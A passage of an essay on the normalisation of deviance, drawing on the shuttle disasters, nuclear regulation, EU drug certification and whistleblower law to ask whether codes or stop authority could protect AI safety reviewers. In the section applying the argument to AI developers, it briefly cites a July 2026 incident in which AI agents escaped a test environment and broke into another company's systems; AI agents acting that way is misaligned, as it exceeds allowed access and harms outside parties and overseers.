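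The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had trouble understanding how NASA could have missed such a trend after Challenger. It found that NASA had made many of the changes the Rogers Commission wanted, but managers had undone them over time as budget cuts moved work to contractors and reduced the staff who oversaw those contractors. Schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected behaviour had all returned. Shuttles had flown 87 missions without a major accident, and the board thought the sheer number of reforms had strengthened people's belief that the system was safe.

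Columbia fits Vaughan's theory better than Challenger does in one respect. Booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos before 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found nothing similar about foam. NASA also described itself as a place where any employee could stop an operation, a description the board did not accept as accurate. Employees who regarded foam damage as routine maintenance would have had little reason to use that right. Engineers did become alarmed after the launch and asked for pictures of the wing. Managers cancelled the request and told them to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures, without explaining how.

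However, Columbia does not independently confirm the theory, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to a footnote in *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. That chapter also states that NASA downgraded the booster joint's danger rating before Challenger, but the Rogers Commission's documents show that the official rating stayed at the highest level. The history of the foam comes from a different chapter and is based on photographs, inspections and dated decisions, so it does not depend on her interpretation.

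### The argument applied to AI developers

In September 2026, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues argued in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are exposed to the same process. They take four mechanisms from research on organisational failure. Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until those who urge caution have to prove their case. Past success gives false assurance, because people take the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, means that the ordinary division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, even if nobody hides anything. Outside oversight weakens as regulators come to rely on the companies they regulate.

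Their evidence for these mechanisms comes from three heavily investigated disasters: Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Operators at Three Mile Island had become used to handling small faults informally, and their practice had drifted far from the written procedures. Standards eroded differently at NASA, where managers approved each exception in a formal review. A code might do more against informal workarounds, since staff can at least compare what they do with a written rule.

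The part about AI is an analogy. Barkett and colleagues point to competition between laboratories and between the United States and China, the use of benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, safety researchers who left in public protest, and companies that write and enforce their own safety frameworks. These facts support the claim that the conditions for erosion are present, but they do not establish that any company has loosened a standard because earlier releases went well. The paper also cites an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident is good evidence of danger, but it does not show whether OpenAI's standards had slipped beforehand.

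Barkett and colleagues concede most of this. They write that "consistency is not proof" and that the departures and revised frameworks would also fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions. They propose checking whether changes to the frameworks follow new safety findings, which would suggest learning, or rivals' releases, which would suggest eroding standards. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's safety margin directly, so this kind of indirect test may be the best available.

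They also cite a review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which they describe as finding consistent evidence of these dynamics in every sector. The review, by Nejc Sedlar, Amy Irwin, Douglas Martin and Ruby Roberts (*Journal of Safety Research*, 2023), makes it less likely that NASA was unusual. But it is a qualitative review of research that applied Vaughan's concept, and researchers tend to apply a concept where they expect to find it. It cannot establish how common erosion is or how often it leads to an accident.

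In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on much of the same research, but they put less emphasis on people ceasing to notice dangers than on organisations failing to act on them. They argue that the hazards were well known before most such disasters, and that organisations failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. They also warn that staff can come to perform risk management as an end in itself.

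### Selection, hindsight and the engineers who objected

Vaughan's critics can point out that the famous cases all ended in disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 hazardous programmes loosen a standard at some point and that two of those 80 have a catastrophe. An investigator who studies only those two will find erosion in both and may think it is nearly always fatal, even though the other 78 also loosened a standard and had no catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their cases how often erosion ends in failure.

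Evidence from outside the disasters is mixed. NASA did ground the shuttles, sometimes for months, over faulty wiring and cracked parts in the fuel system. The Columbia board thought these problems got attention because their connection to losing a shuttle was obvious. So the same agency, under similar pressure, could hold a standard when the danger was clear. But in 2005, on the first flight after Columbia, NASA launched Discovery with a piece of foam that it knew posed a risk, according to The Space Review. Foam came off again but missed the shuttle. "We were lucky," NASA's Wayne Hale said, as SpaceNews reported. An agency can evidently accept a known hazard without a disaster following, though this is one more case from NASA.

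Hindsight is a more complicated objection. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette, in which "we got away with it last time" becomes a reason to lower the standard. The Columbia board replied that a Russian roulette player knows that they may die, whereas NASA's staff looked at one incident at a time and saw good flights between the bad ones. This fairly describes how the risk looked to them, but they could see without hindsight that 0.171 was more than 0.090. The physicist and astronaut Sally Ride, also on the commission, put it to Mulloy that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle joint, he should have doubted it for the other joints too.

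Evidence of the link with cold weather was also available beforehand. On the eve of the launch, managers compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The commission included the undamaged flights and found ring damage on three of the twenty flights launched with the joints at 66°F or above, compared with all four launched at 63°F or below. Thiokol had also tested the rubber by June 1985. At 75°F a ring lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

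The strongest evidence against Vaughan is the written warnings of several engineers who had not come to regard the damage as normal. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly warned Robert Lund of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling began a report with the word "HELP!", and by December he was telling colleagues that Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals. The Columbia board answered that some engineers did dissent in the last months but that the managers' view prevailed.

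The dates suggest that both sides are partly right. Boisjoly wrote in his memo that the position until then had been "to fly without fear of failure", that accepting it was a mistake, and that the damage on flight 51-B had changed it. The erosion of standards explains Thiokol's conduct before the summer of 1985 fairly well, even among the engineers who later fought the launch. After that, some of those engineers knew the danger but could not get the company to act. Ebeling admitted that he had voiced his view on shipping motors, but "not to the right people". A code could have told him whom to approach, though by then Lund already had Boisjoly's warning.

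### Rules that might slow erosion

Erosion usually takes years, which Vaughan saw as an opportunity because it gives an organisation more chances to step in. A code or company framework could try to force such moments by fixing the pass mark before testing begins. Thiokol worked out its limit of 0.090 inches only after gas had damaged the rings, and that limit permitted the next flight. However, both shuttle cases began with a strict standard written in advance, which NASA waived or ignored. Mulloy could waive his own constraint as often as he liked. A fixed criterion therefore also needs a clause on exceptions that specifies who may grant them, when they expire and how many the organisation may grant before it has to stop.

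Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the management chain that is under pressure to release. Ray's memos of 1978 and 1979, which apparently went unanswered, show why this might help. But a written answer can be wrong. In August 1985 Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters in detail on the rings, calling the lack of a good second seal "most critical" but still concluding that it was safe to fly. The rule would work best if the person who objected could reply and an outsider then had to choose between the two positions.

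Their other main proposal is that each new generation of AI systems should need its own evidence of safety, with past releases treated as "precedent rather than proof". NASA reviewed every flight separately, but its reviewers mostly asked whether the latest damage resembled earlier damage. A better rule would have required evidence that the rings would seal in the conditions expected at the next launch. Thiokol had almost none for a launch as cold as Challenger's. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to rerun the full set of tests on the version due for release, without relying on the previous version's good behaviour.

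None of these rules appears to have been tested directly. Barkett and colleagues cite no trial, and the studies they propose would look for erosion without showing which clause prevents it. The nearest thing to a field trial is a discouraging example from NASA, which introduced the labels "in-family" and "out-of-family" after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention than familiar ones. The labels had that effect, but by 2002 NASA was treating foam strikes as "in-family", so they got less attention.

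## The view that reviews survive only where reviewers have power

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers knew enough to object and were willing to, but four executives approved the launch without them. Sceptics about professional codes regard this as the usual outcome. They argue that a code can only describe what reviewers ought to do, and that whether reviewers can do it depends on who has the final say, who pays for their work and what happens to them afterwards.

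With stop authority, the tester with sixty tests still to run could prevent the Friday launch, and the manager would have to persuade them to allow it. But a manager who controls the testing budget can pay for only thirty tests next time, and one who writes the tester's appraisal can transfer them six months later. The tester therefore also needs a budget and a reporting line that bypass the people responsible for the launch, as well as protection from retaliation. Each of these safeguards does little without the others. Protection from retaliation lets the tester object safely, but the product can still ship if the tester has no authority to stop it. A tester who has that authority but no protection may lose the job after using it once.

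Kroll and colleagues recommend some of this for AI, including senior posts for safety staff and incentives for "curmudgeons", their word for relentlessly critical people. They present these as improvements and accept that no measure will make a system completely safe. The sceptics make the stronger claim that a review without formal powers will give way under pressure, whatever its staff believe. Spaceflight, nuclear power and medicine manufacturing have each tried giving reviewers such powers.

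### Technical authority at NASA

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission told NASA to set up a safety office that was independent of its programmes and had direct authority across the agency. NASA opened the office in July 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that its head never had that authority. Safety staff at NASA's field centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they checked. Congress's auditors warned about this in 1990, but NASA did not change the funding. In 2002, before Columbia broke up in February 2003, a task force proposed that each launch should need three separate approvals, one of them from an independent safety body that could stop any launch.

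The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the third key an imperfect solution. It wanted a technical authority that would set the shuttle's standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. Stephen Turcotte, a board member whom Warwick quoted in FlightGlobal, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Only the technical authority could grant waivers, so the booster manager who waived his own launch constraint six times before Challenger could not have done so. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

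NASA adopted a version of this for all its spaceflight programmes, according to the *Technical Authority FAQs*. The agency's governance handbook, NASA (2020), describes three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. They get their power from the Administrator, who heads the agency, and their funding from outside the programmes. They rule on requests to waive the technical standards in their charge. Staff who disagree with a decision can also file a formal dissent. Both sides write down the facts they agree on and their own positions, then present these together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal all the way to the Administrator, and managers who reject a dissent must explain why.

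This gives reviewers considerable power over a programme manager, but none over the Administrator, who also answers to the president and Congress for the schedule. That limit mattered in June 2006, when NASA was deciding whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. Foam could break off from small ramps on the fuel tank, and NASA had classed the risk as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that catastrophic damage was more likely than not over about a hundred flights. No shuttle had flown with a system in that class before. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that the safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted against the launch. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, approved it. He wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010, and he did not think the foam threatened the crew.

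Neither man appealed. Each wrote on the launch certificate that he was "no-go" but did not object to the flight, because the astronauts could shelter on the station if foam damaged the shuttle. O'Connor said he had voted no so that the decision would go to the top, and he saw no reason to "throw my badge down". He conceded that launching a rescue shuttle with the same ramps would have been a hard decision. Discovery flew on 4 July and returned safely, but one safe flight is weak evidence about a risk of this size.

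Strictly speaking, O'Connor and Scolese did not have stop authority. But unlike the Thiokol engineers' objections, theirs reached the person who made the final decision, and the public learned of them before the launch.

A harder case came in 2024, when Boeing's Starliner carried two astronauts to the space station on its first crewed flight. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the craft could dock only after four of them recovered. NASA spent about two months deciding whether to bring the crew home in it. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA: Starliner Will Return Empty* (2024) reported that in August all the groups NASA polled, including the three technical authorities, agreed to send it back empty. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel (2025), which advises NASA and Congress, praised the decision, writing that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice" and that NASA had demanded proof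 of safety, so dissenters did not have to prove danger.

NASA's own investigators later interviewed 66 people and got a different account. *We failed them* (The Space Review, 2026) reports that some interviewees felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One compared opposing the programme to "pushing a rock uphill", and others described yelling in meetings. In 2024, The Space Review had quoted the programme's manager, Steve Stich, calling the same debate "a tense technical discussion". NASA now accepts that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts influenced engineering decisions. The investigators' account is probably the better guide to how free people felt to object, because they questioned the participants, whereas the panel watched some of the meetings from outside.

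Refusing was also unusually easy that August, because a SpaceX capsule could bring the astronauts home and Starliner had already met the goals that required a crew. Before the launch, when a refusal would have meant another delay, NASA accepted the thruster risk without resolving its cause, although thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel also could not work out how NASA came to waive a backup requirement for the crew capsule's thrusters, apparently without the data to justify it. One of those thrusters failed during the empty return, and if the remaining one for the same direction had failed too, a crew on board would have died. Control over such waivers was the main power the Columbia board had wanted to take from the programmes twenty-one years earlier.

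In its next report, the panel said that technical authority needs consistent standards, adequate resources, lasting support from leaders and independence from cost and schedule pressure. The panel worried that staff losses and uncertain budgets were weakening NASA's oversight, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026).

### Millstone and Davis-Besse

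A nuclear plant's staff cannot usually overrule its owner, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can shut the plant. The NRC also forbids operators to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate them with back pay, and the NRC can fine the operator. In May 1996 the NRC added a policy statement on what it calls a safety-conscious work environment. The NRC expects managers to encourage concerns, review them promptly, rank them by importance for safety and tell the employee the result. Unlike the ban on retaliation, the policy statement is not binding.

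The NRC issued it during a scandal at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut. In the early 1990s an engineer there, George Galatis, noticed that crews at the oldest reactor routinely moved the entire core into the cooling pool during refuelling. The plant's safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. Moving all the fuel at once shortened the shutdown, but it put more heat into the pool than the analysis allowed for. Galatis spent years trying to get the owner, Northeast Utilities, to deal with the problem, and *Time* put his story on its cover in March 1996. Other employees had complained of retaliation too.

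By the end of that month all three reactors were shut, and the NRC decided that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. In October the NRC ordered the company to hire an independent firm to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns. The firm interviewed staff, followed individual cases and reported to the NRC in public. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, while the oldest never ran again. The NRC also fined the company $2.1 million, a record at the time, but the lost electricity cost far more.

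Millstone is probably the best evidence for the sceptics' view. Retaliation was banned throughout the years when employees complained of it, and the company changed course only when it had to satisfy the regulator before it could earn money from its reactors. However, the remedy was slow and came after a national magazine had taken up the case. It also depended on the regulator's willingness to keep a plant closed.

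At Davis-Besse in Ohio the NRC was less willing. In 2001 inspectors elsewhere had found dangerous cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid. The NRC asked the plants most at risk to inspect their tubes by 31 December. FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for its refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but the agency then accepted a compromise date of 16 February 2002. When workers examined the lid, they found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressurised water.

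The warning signs went back years. Rust from the lid had been clogging the filters of the plant's air monitors, and workers were changing them every couple of days instead of the usual once a month. During the 2000 refuelling, workers left acid deposits on the lid because they ran out of time to clean it. In its own investigation, FirstEnergy blamed managers for concentrating on production and doing the minimum that regulations required. This resembles what Vaughan described at NASA, and legal protection for staff who raised concerns did not prevent it.

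The regulator's conduct is more troubling for the sceptics, because the NRC had all the authority it needed. Its inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the later date largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the agency had in effect required absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the legal test was whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, disputed these findings. FirstEnergy had also misled the agency about the condition of the lid, and later paid a $5.45 million fine and a further $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC's staff might well have issued the order if they had known the truth. But they had drafted it on the evidence available, and they put it aside partly because of the schedule of a company they did not work for.

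### The Qualified Person in European medicine

The European Union gives an individual employee something much closer to stop authority. A 2001 directive, which carried over a system from the 1970s, requires every medicine manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person. This is usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with a relevant degree and two years of experience in making and testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's official authorisation. The company cannot legally release the batch without this certification.

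Several details of the directive protect this power. The manufacturer must provide the facilities the Qualified Person needs and tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. A company can still dismiss someone who refuses to certify, but doing so would attract attention. The authorisation also specifies the tests a batch must pass. Because a regulator would have approved that list in advance, a Qualified Person with thirty results out of ninety would not need to argue about whether thirty was "appropriate", as the AI tester does.

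The power has limits. Qualified Persons are usually employed by the manufacturer, as were the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the US aviation regulator. A large manufacturer may employ several, and the directive does not expressly forbid a manager from asking a second one after the first has refused. EU guidance also lets them certify a batch after an unexpected manufacturing deviation, provided that the batch still meets its specifications and someone has assessed the effect on quality and safety. This is sensible, but a recurring deviation could come to seem normal, as O-ring damage did.

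Nobody appears to publish figures on how often Qualified Persons refuse to certify, so their effect under deadline pressure is hard to measure. One notable failure had nothing to do with deadlines. In July 2018 European regulators recalled many batches of valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, because they contained a probable carcinogen. The impurity came from a change that a Chinese supplier had made to its production process in 2012. Qualified Persons had certified the batches for years because the required tests didn't cover it. The authority to stop a release that fails a fixed list of tests is a good way to enforce those tests, but it does little about dangers the list omits. AI testers would often face this problem, since new models can fail in ways nobody has yet written a test for.

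The directive also requires member states to ensure that Qualified Persons do their duty, either through administrative measures or through a professional code of conduct. National authorities may suspend a Qualified Person facing disciplinary proceedings. EU law therefore treats a code as one way to make people use a power they already have.

### Professional codes in court

AI testers have no comparable power, so one who refuses to approve a release may have to rely on the courts. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. Many states make an exception if the dismissal violates public policy. IEEE had made a similar argument in the Bay Area Rapid Transit case, which ended in a settlement. A few years later, New Jersey's supreme court considered whether a professional code can express public policy.

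*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980) concerned Grace Pierce, a doctor who helped develop a liquid medicine for diarrhoea. The formula contained a large amount of saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer, and infants would be among the patients. Everyone on the project team at first considered the formula unsuitable. The others gave way under pressure from management, but Pierce, the only doctor on the team, still refused to prepare it for trials. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued, arguing that the Hippocratic oath forbade her to continue.

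The court accepted that employees can sue if their employer fires them for refusing to violate "a clear mandate of public policy", and that a professional code may sometimes contain such a mandate. A code that serves only the profession's own interests would probably not qualify. Pierce still lost, with one judge dissenting. The majority thought the oath too general to prohibit the research, and saw no immediate danger because the company could not give the drug to people until the Food and Drug Administration allowed the trials. It also feared chaos if one doctor's conscience could decide whether a project went ahead.

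Colorado's supreme court was more receptive in *Rocky Mountain Hospital v. Mariani* (1996). Diana Mariani, a certified public accountant, lost her job at a health insurer after she objected to accounting that she considered misleading. The court held that the state board of accountancy's rule against knowingly misrepresenting facts could be a source of public policy, and it let her case go to trial. But it required that such a code serve the public more than the profession and give the employee a clear instruction, and that judges also weigh the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

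Mariani had two advantages over Pierce. A public body had written her rule under powers granted by statute, and the rule prohibited a specific act. ACM's code has neither, and its clause on systems whose risks nobody can predict leaves the tester to judge whether a system fits that description. A court would therefore probably find it easier to protect a tester who refuses to sign a false statement that all ninety tests are complete than one who considers thirty too few. People drafting a code for AI staff could therefore name the documents that nobody may sign until specified facts are true. The tester would still need to be in a state whose courts accept such claims, and would probably have lost the job long before the case ended.

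### Whistleblower law for AI staff

Legislators have begun to protect AI staff more directly, after disputed dismissals at OpenAI helped to publicise the need. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 gives special protection to employees based in the state who assess or manage catastrophic risks. A developer of the most advanced models may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from such a risk, or a breach of the Act, and may not use a contract to stop them reporting either. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

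An older California law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a state or federal statute, and those who refuse to take part in a breach. SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework binding, so if the framework promises all ninety tests, approving the model after thirty could break the law, and the tester would have a good argument that the company may not punish a refusal. If the ninety tests are only in an internal plan, the tester would have to point to a catastrophic danger, which SB 53 defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Thirty clean results and sixty missing ones do not establish such a danger, so the burden of proof again falls on the tester.

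The penalties are small for large developers. The law fines them up to $1 million for each violation of their frameworks, and it counts only companies with annual revenue above $500 million as large. One fine is therefore less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a company might gain more than that by launching a week earlier.

In Europe, protection comes partly from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign, not individuals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least its safety chapter, and Meta has declined. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, and to keep their risk staff independent and properly resourced. Kodama and Chen add that from August 2026 the EU's Whistleblowing Directive also covers reports of breaches of the AI Act by employees whose contracts fall under EU law.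 Once an employee shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the directive requires the employer to prove that the two were unconnected. Employees elsewhere can use the European AI Office's online reporting tool but may not have the same protection.

The Code of Practice also recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before its release. This may help a tester facing a Friday launch more than any whistleblower clause would, because it addresses the shortened review itself.

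Congress does not appear to have passed a whistleblower law specifically for AI staff by December 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of serious dangers even if no law had been broken. Staff could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Existing federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, so it would help a tester only if the company had also misled its investors.

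All these laws protect people who report a danger, and some protect people who refuse to break the law, but none lets a tester stop a release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can currently heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They propose independent outside auditors with access to confidential information, who would have to disclose their financial ties and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. These auditors would report to boards and sometimes to regulators, so someone else would still have to decide whether to delay a release.

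### Powers that nobody uses

Defenders of codes can reply that formal powers achieve nothing if the people who hold them do not think they should use them. Robert Lund could have withheld his approval the night before the Challenger launch, and the NRC could have issued the shutdown order it had prepared for Davis-Besse, but neither did. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find safety staff closely involved at every level of the shuttle programme, but found them mostly silent about the foam. Their lack of independence explains some of that silence, but so does the habit of treating foam as a routine maintenance issue.

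Some organisations deal with this by requiring people to use the power they have. In the 1980s, Berkeley researchers studying US aircraft carriers found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck could suspend landings without asking anyone, and was obliged to do so on seeing a danger. Officers might review the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for a mistaken call and often praised them publicly for a correct one. The Navy's nuclear propulsion programme places a similar duty on its managers, who must examine a proposal critically themselves if nobody offers a minority opinion.

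A hypothetical example shows how power and a norm work together. Suppose a reviewer notices a serious fault 80% of the time, is willing to stop the release 50% of the time and has the power to stop it 25% of the time. If these are independent, the reviewer stops only 10% of faulty releases. A code that raised willingness to 90% would increase this to 18%. Full authority to stop releases, without the code, would increase it to 40%, and both together would increase it to 72%. Power makes the larger difference here because I assumed it was the scarcest of the three. At Davis-Besse, the regulator had all the power it needed but was not willing enough to use it.

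Stop authority can also do harm, because reviewers who bear no responsibility for the schedule may delay a useful product over a remote risk, and patients can suffer when a medicine arrives late. New Jersey's judges had this in mind when they worried about chaos. NASA tries to limit the problem by requiring a clear rationale for a formal dissent. But a strict reading of that requirement might have counted against Roger Boisjoly, who had no numerical estimate of the danger on the eve of the Challenger launch.

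### Learning from organisations that succeed

Much of the case for independent reviewers comes from studies of high-reliability organisations, which have a selection problem. Vaughan started from a disaster, but these researchers chose organisations with excellent records, so their studies would leave out any that had the same safety arrangements and still had accidents. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory on US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). No weapon had ever gone off by accident, but he found a series of close calls in the system's records and a tendency to play them down.

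The Columbia board made a similar selection when it compared NASA with three organisations that had largely avoided accidents. One was the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. That record is long enough to be informative, unlike NASA's run of safe flights before the Challenger accident. If the true rate had been one accident in every 1,800 reactor-years, a record that good would have occurred only about 5% of the time. The programme was therefore very probably safe, but we cannot tell from its record how much of that safety came from independent technical authority and how much from rigorous training, stable funding or directors who serve at least eight years.

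The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks launches for the US Air Force, has its own engineers and laboratories and faces no schedule or cost pressure. The board reported that 2.9% of the launches the corporation verified failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. The difference is large, but the two groups may have used different rockets, and the Air Force could perhaps afford more testing.

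The Navy created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, two months after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Programme managers cannot relax its requirements without approval from the separate organisations that own the standards and check compliance. Navy officials told Congress in 2003 that sixteen submarines had sunk outside combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarine design and training also improved over those decades, so SUBSAFE cannot account for the whole improvement. But this before-and-after comparison includes the failures that preceded the reform, which most studies of successful organisations leave out.

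None of these cases shows that formal power is necessary. The engineers Davis interviewed seemed to have the final word on safety largely by custom. To learn whether such a custom can withstand a serious deadline, researchers would need to compare how companies with the custom and companies with formal stop authority respond to the same kind of pressure, and nobody appears to have done so.

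## Whether reading or signing a code changes decisions

A code might help the tester in the opening example by changing their mind about signing. To test this, researchers show a code to some people and not to others, give everyone the same dilemmas, and compare the answers. Other experiments replace the code with a moral reminder or an oath.

### The experiment with ACM's code

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the code of the ACM, a computing society, on 63 students and 105 professional developers. The students, from a third-year software engineering course, earned extra credit. A survey company recruited the professionals, who all worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience. All participants imagined they had just become lead programmer at a medium-sized technology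 company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that high ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

Participants then read 11 short scenarios and, for each one, chose between two actions or answered "unsure". Most came from questions that programmers had posted on the website Stack Exchange, and the others came from an earlier study of business students. The researchers preferred dilemmas that had divided a small pilot group, because a code can make little difference when the answer is obvious.

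Reading the code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or for professionals. The table gives the professionals' answers to ten of the vignettes. The second column is an interpretation of the code, since the researchers did not mark any answer as correct.

| Situation | Answer closer to the code | Chosen by those shown the code (49) | Chosen by the others (56) |
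|---|---|---|---|
| The company president asks about a former employer's secret product | Refuse to discuss it | 35% | 20% |
| A new device exceeds a legal limit | Don't write software that hides this from regulators | 55% | 57% |
| Old code may support an injured customer's lawsuit | Tell the customer | 63% | 61% |
| A competitor's website has a serious security hole | Tell the competitor | 71% | 59% |
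| An advertiser offers to buy user data | Decline | 59% | 46% |
| An automatic "kill switch" will disable software in an intensive care unit that has not paid | Remove the switch | 71% | 50% |
| A deadline is close and computers must stay in the office | Work late there | 84% | 84% |
| A specification for a new customer has a large flaw | Tell the customer | 65% | 54% |
| A customer's financial system had a critical bug, now fixed | Tell the customer | 51% | 48% |
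| A customer offers private work on the side | Tell the manager | 71% | 66% |

In the remaining vignette, respondents had to decide whether to pass on a message about a family problem just before a colleague's sales pitch. The code offers no obvious answer, and about two-thirds of each group would have passed it on.

The vignette about the new device comes closest to a decision under release pressure, because waiting for a legal version would probably let a rival reach the market first. The researchers modelled it on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals shown the code, 21 said they would start writing the test-detecting software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

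Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more than knowing the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal after the questionnaire had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that comparing a decision with a notorious case may influence developers more than a code does. However, they could not randomly assign students to know about the scandal. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, and someone who had just agreed to cheat a regulator might avoid mentioning Volkswagen. Only one professional mentioned it, so the study cannot show whether the pattern holds for experienced developers.

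### What the null result can exclude

A study that finds no effect is informative only if it would probably have found one that existed. Statisticians call this probability the study's power. For a yes-or-no choice, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

2.8 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *p* is the share of people who choose yes and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 49 and 56 professionals and *p* near 50%, this comes to about 27 percentage points. The code would have had to raise the share who made a given choice from about 37% to 64% before the researchers could expect to notice. With 29 and 34 students, it would have needed to make a difference of about 35 points.

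These figures slightly overstate the study's ability to detect an effect. The researchers tested each of the 11 vignettes separately and used a stricter threshold to avoid false positives. If the code had affected only one vignette, the difference among professionals would have had to be about 36 points for the study to detect it. An effect of ten points would be very useful to a manager or a professional society, but even without the stricter threshold, the study had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it on any single vignette. It would have needed nearly 400 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably.

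The largest difference among professionals was 21 points, on the vignette about the hospital's kill switch. If this had been the only vignette, the researchers' test would have given a p-value of about .02, which they would have reported as significant. But with 11 independent tests, chance alone produces at least one result below .05 about 43% of the time, so they were right not to emphasize it.

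In eight of the table's ten rows, professionals shown the code chose the answer closer to it more often than those not shown it. The average gap across all ten rows is about eight points for professionals and about five for students. This is weak evidence, because the same people answered every vignette and nobody planned the comparison in advance, but it fits a small benefit at least as well as no benefit. The headline of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), goes well beyond the data. In the text, Emerson Murphy-Hill says more carefully that the team was "unable to find any effect".

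The comparison group had also heard that the company valued high ethical standards. The experiment therefore measured what a detailed code adds to a general appeal to ethics, which may be less than it adds when ethics isn't mentioned at all. The researchers checked whether students had opened the code but, for privacy reasons, did not check the professionals, some of whom may have skimmed it.

A more serious limitation for safety reviews is that participants were under no real pressure. Some vignettes mentioned a reluctant manager or a competitor, but participants had no launch to delay or job to lose, and none had to approve a product after an unfinished review. Real pressure could weaken a code's influence by making the code riskier to follow. It could also strengthen that influence, because a reviewer who wants to refuse may want a published rule to cite.

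### Earlier studies of codes

The experiment partly repeated one by Cleek and Leonard (1998), in *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* They gave 150 business students seven scenarios and concluded that company codes did not influence ethical decisions. The two studies used similar questionnaires and neither found an effect, but two small studies can easily miss a modest one.

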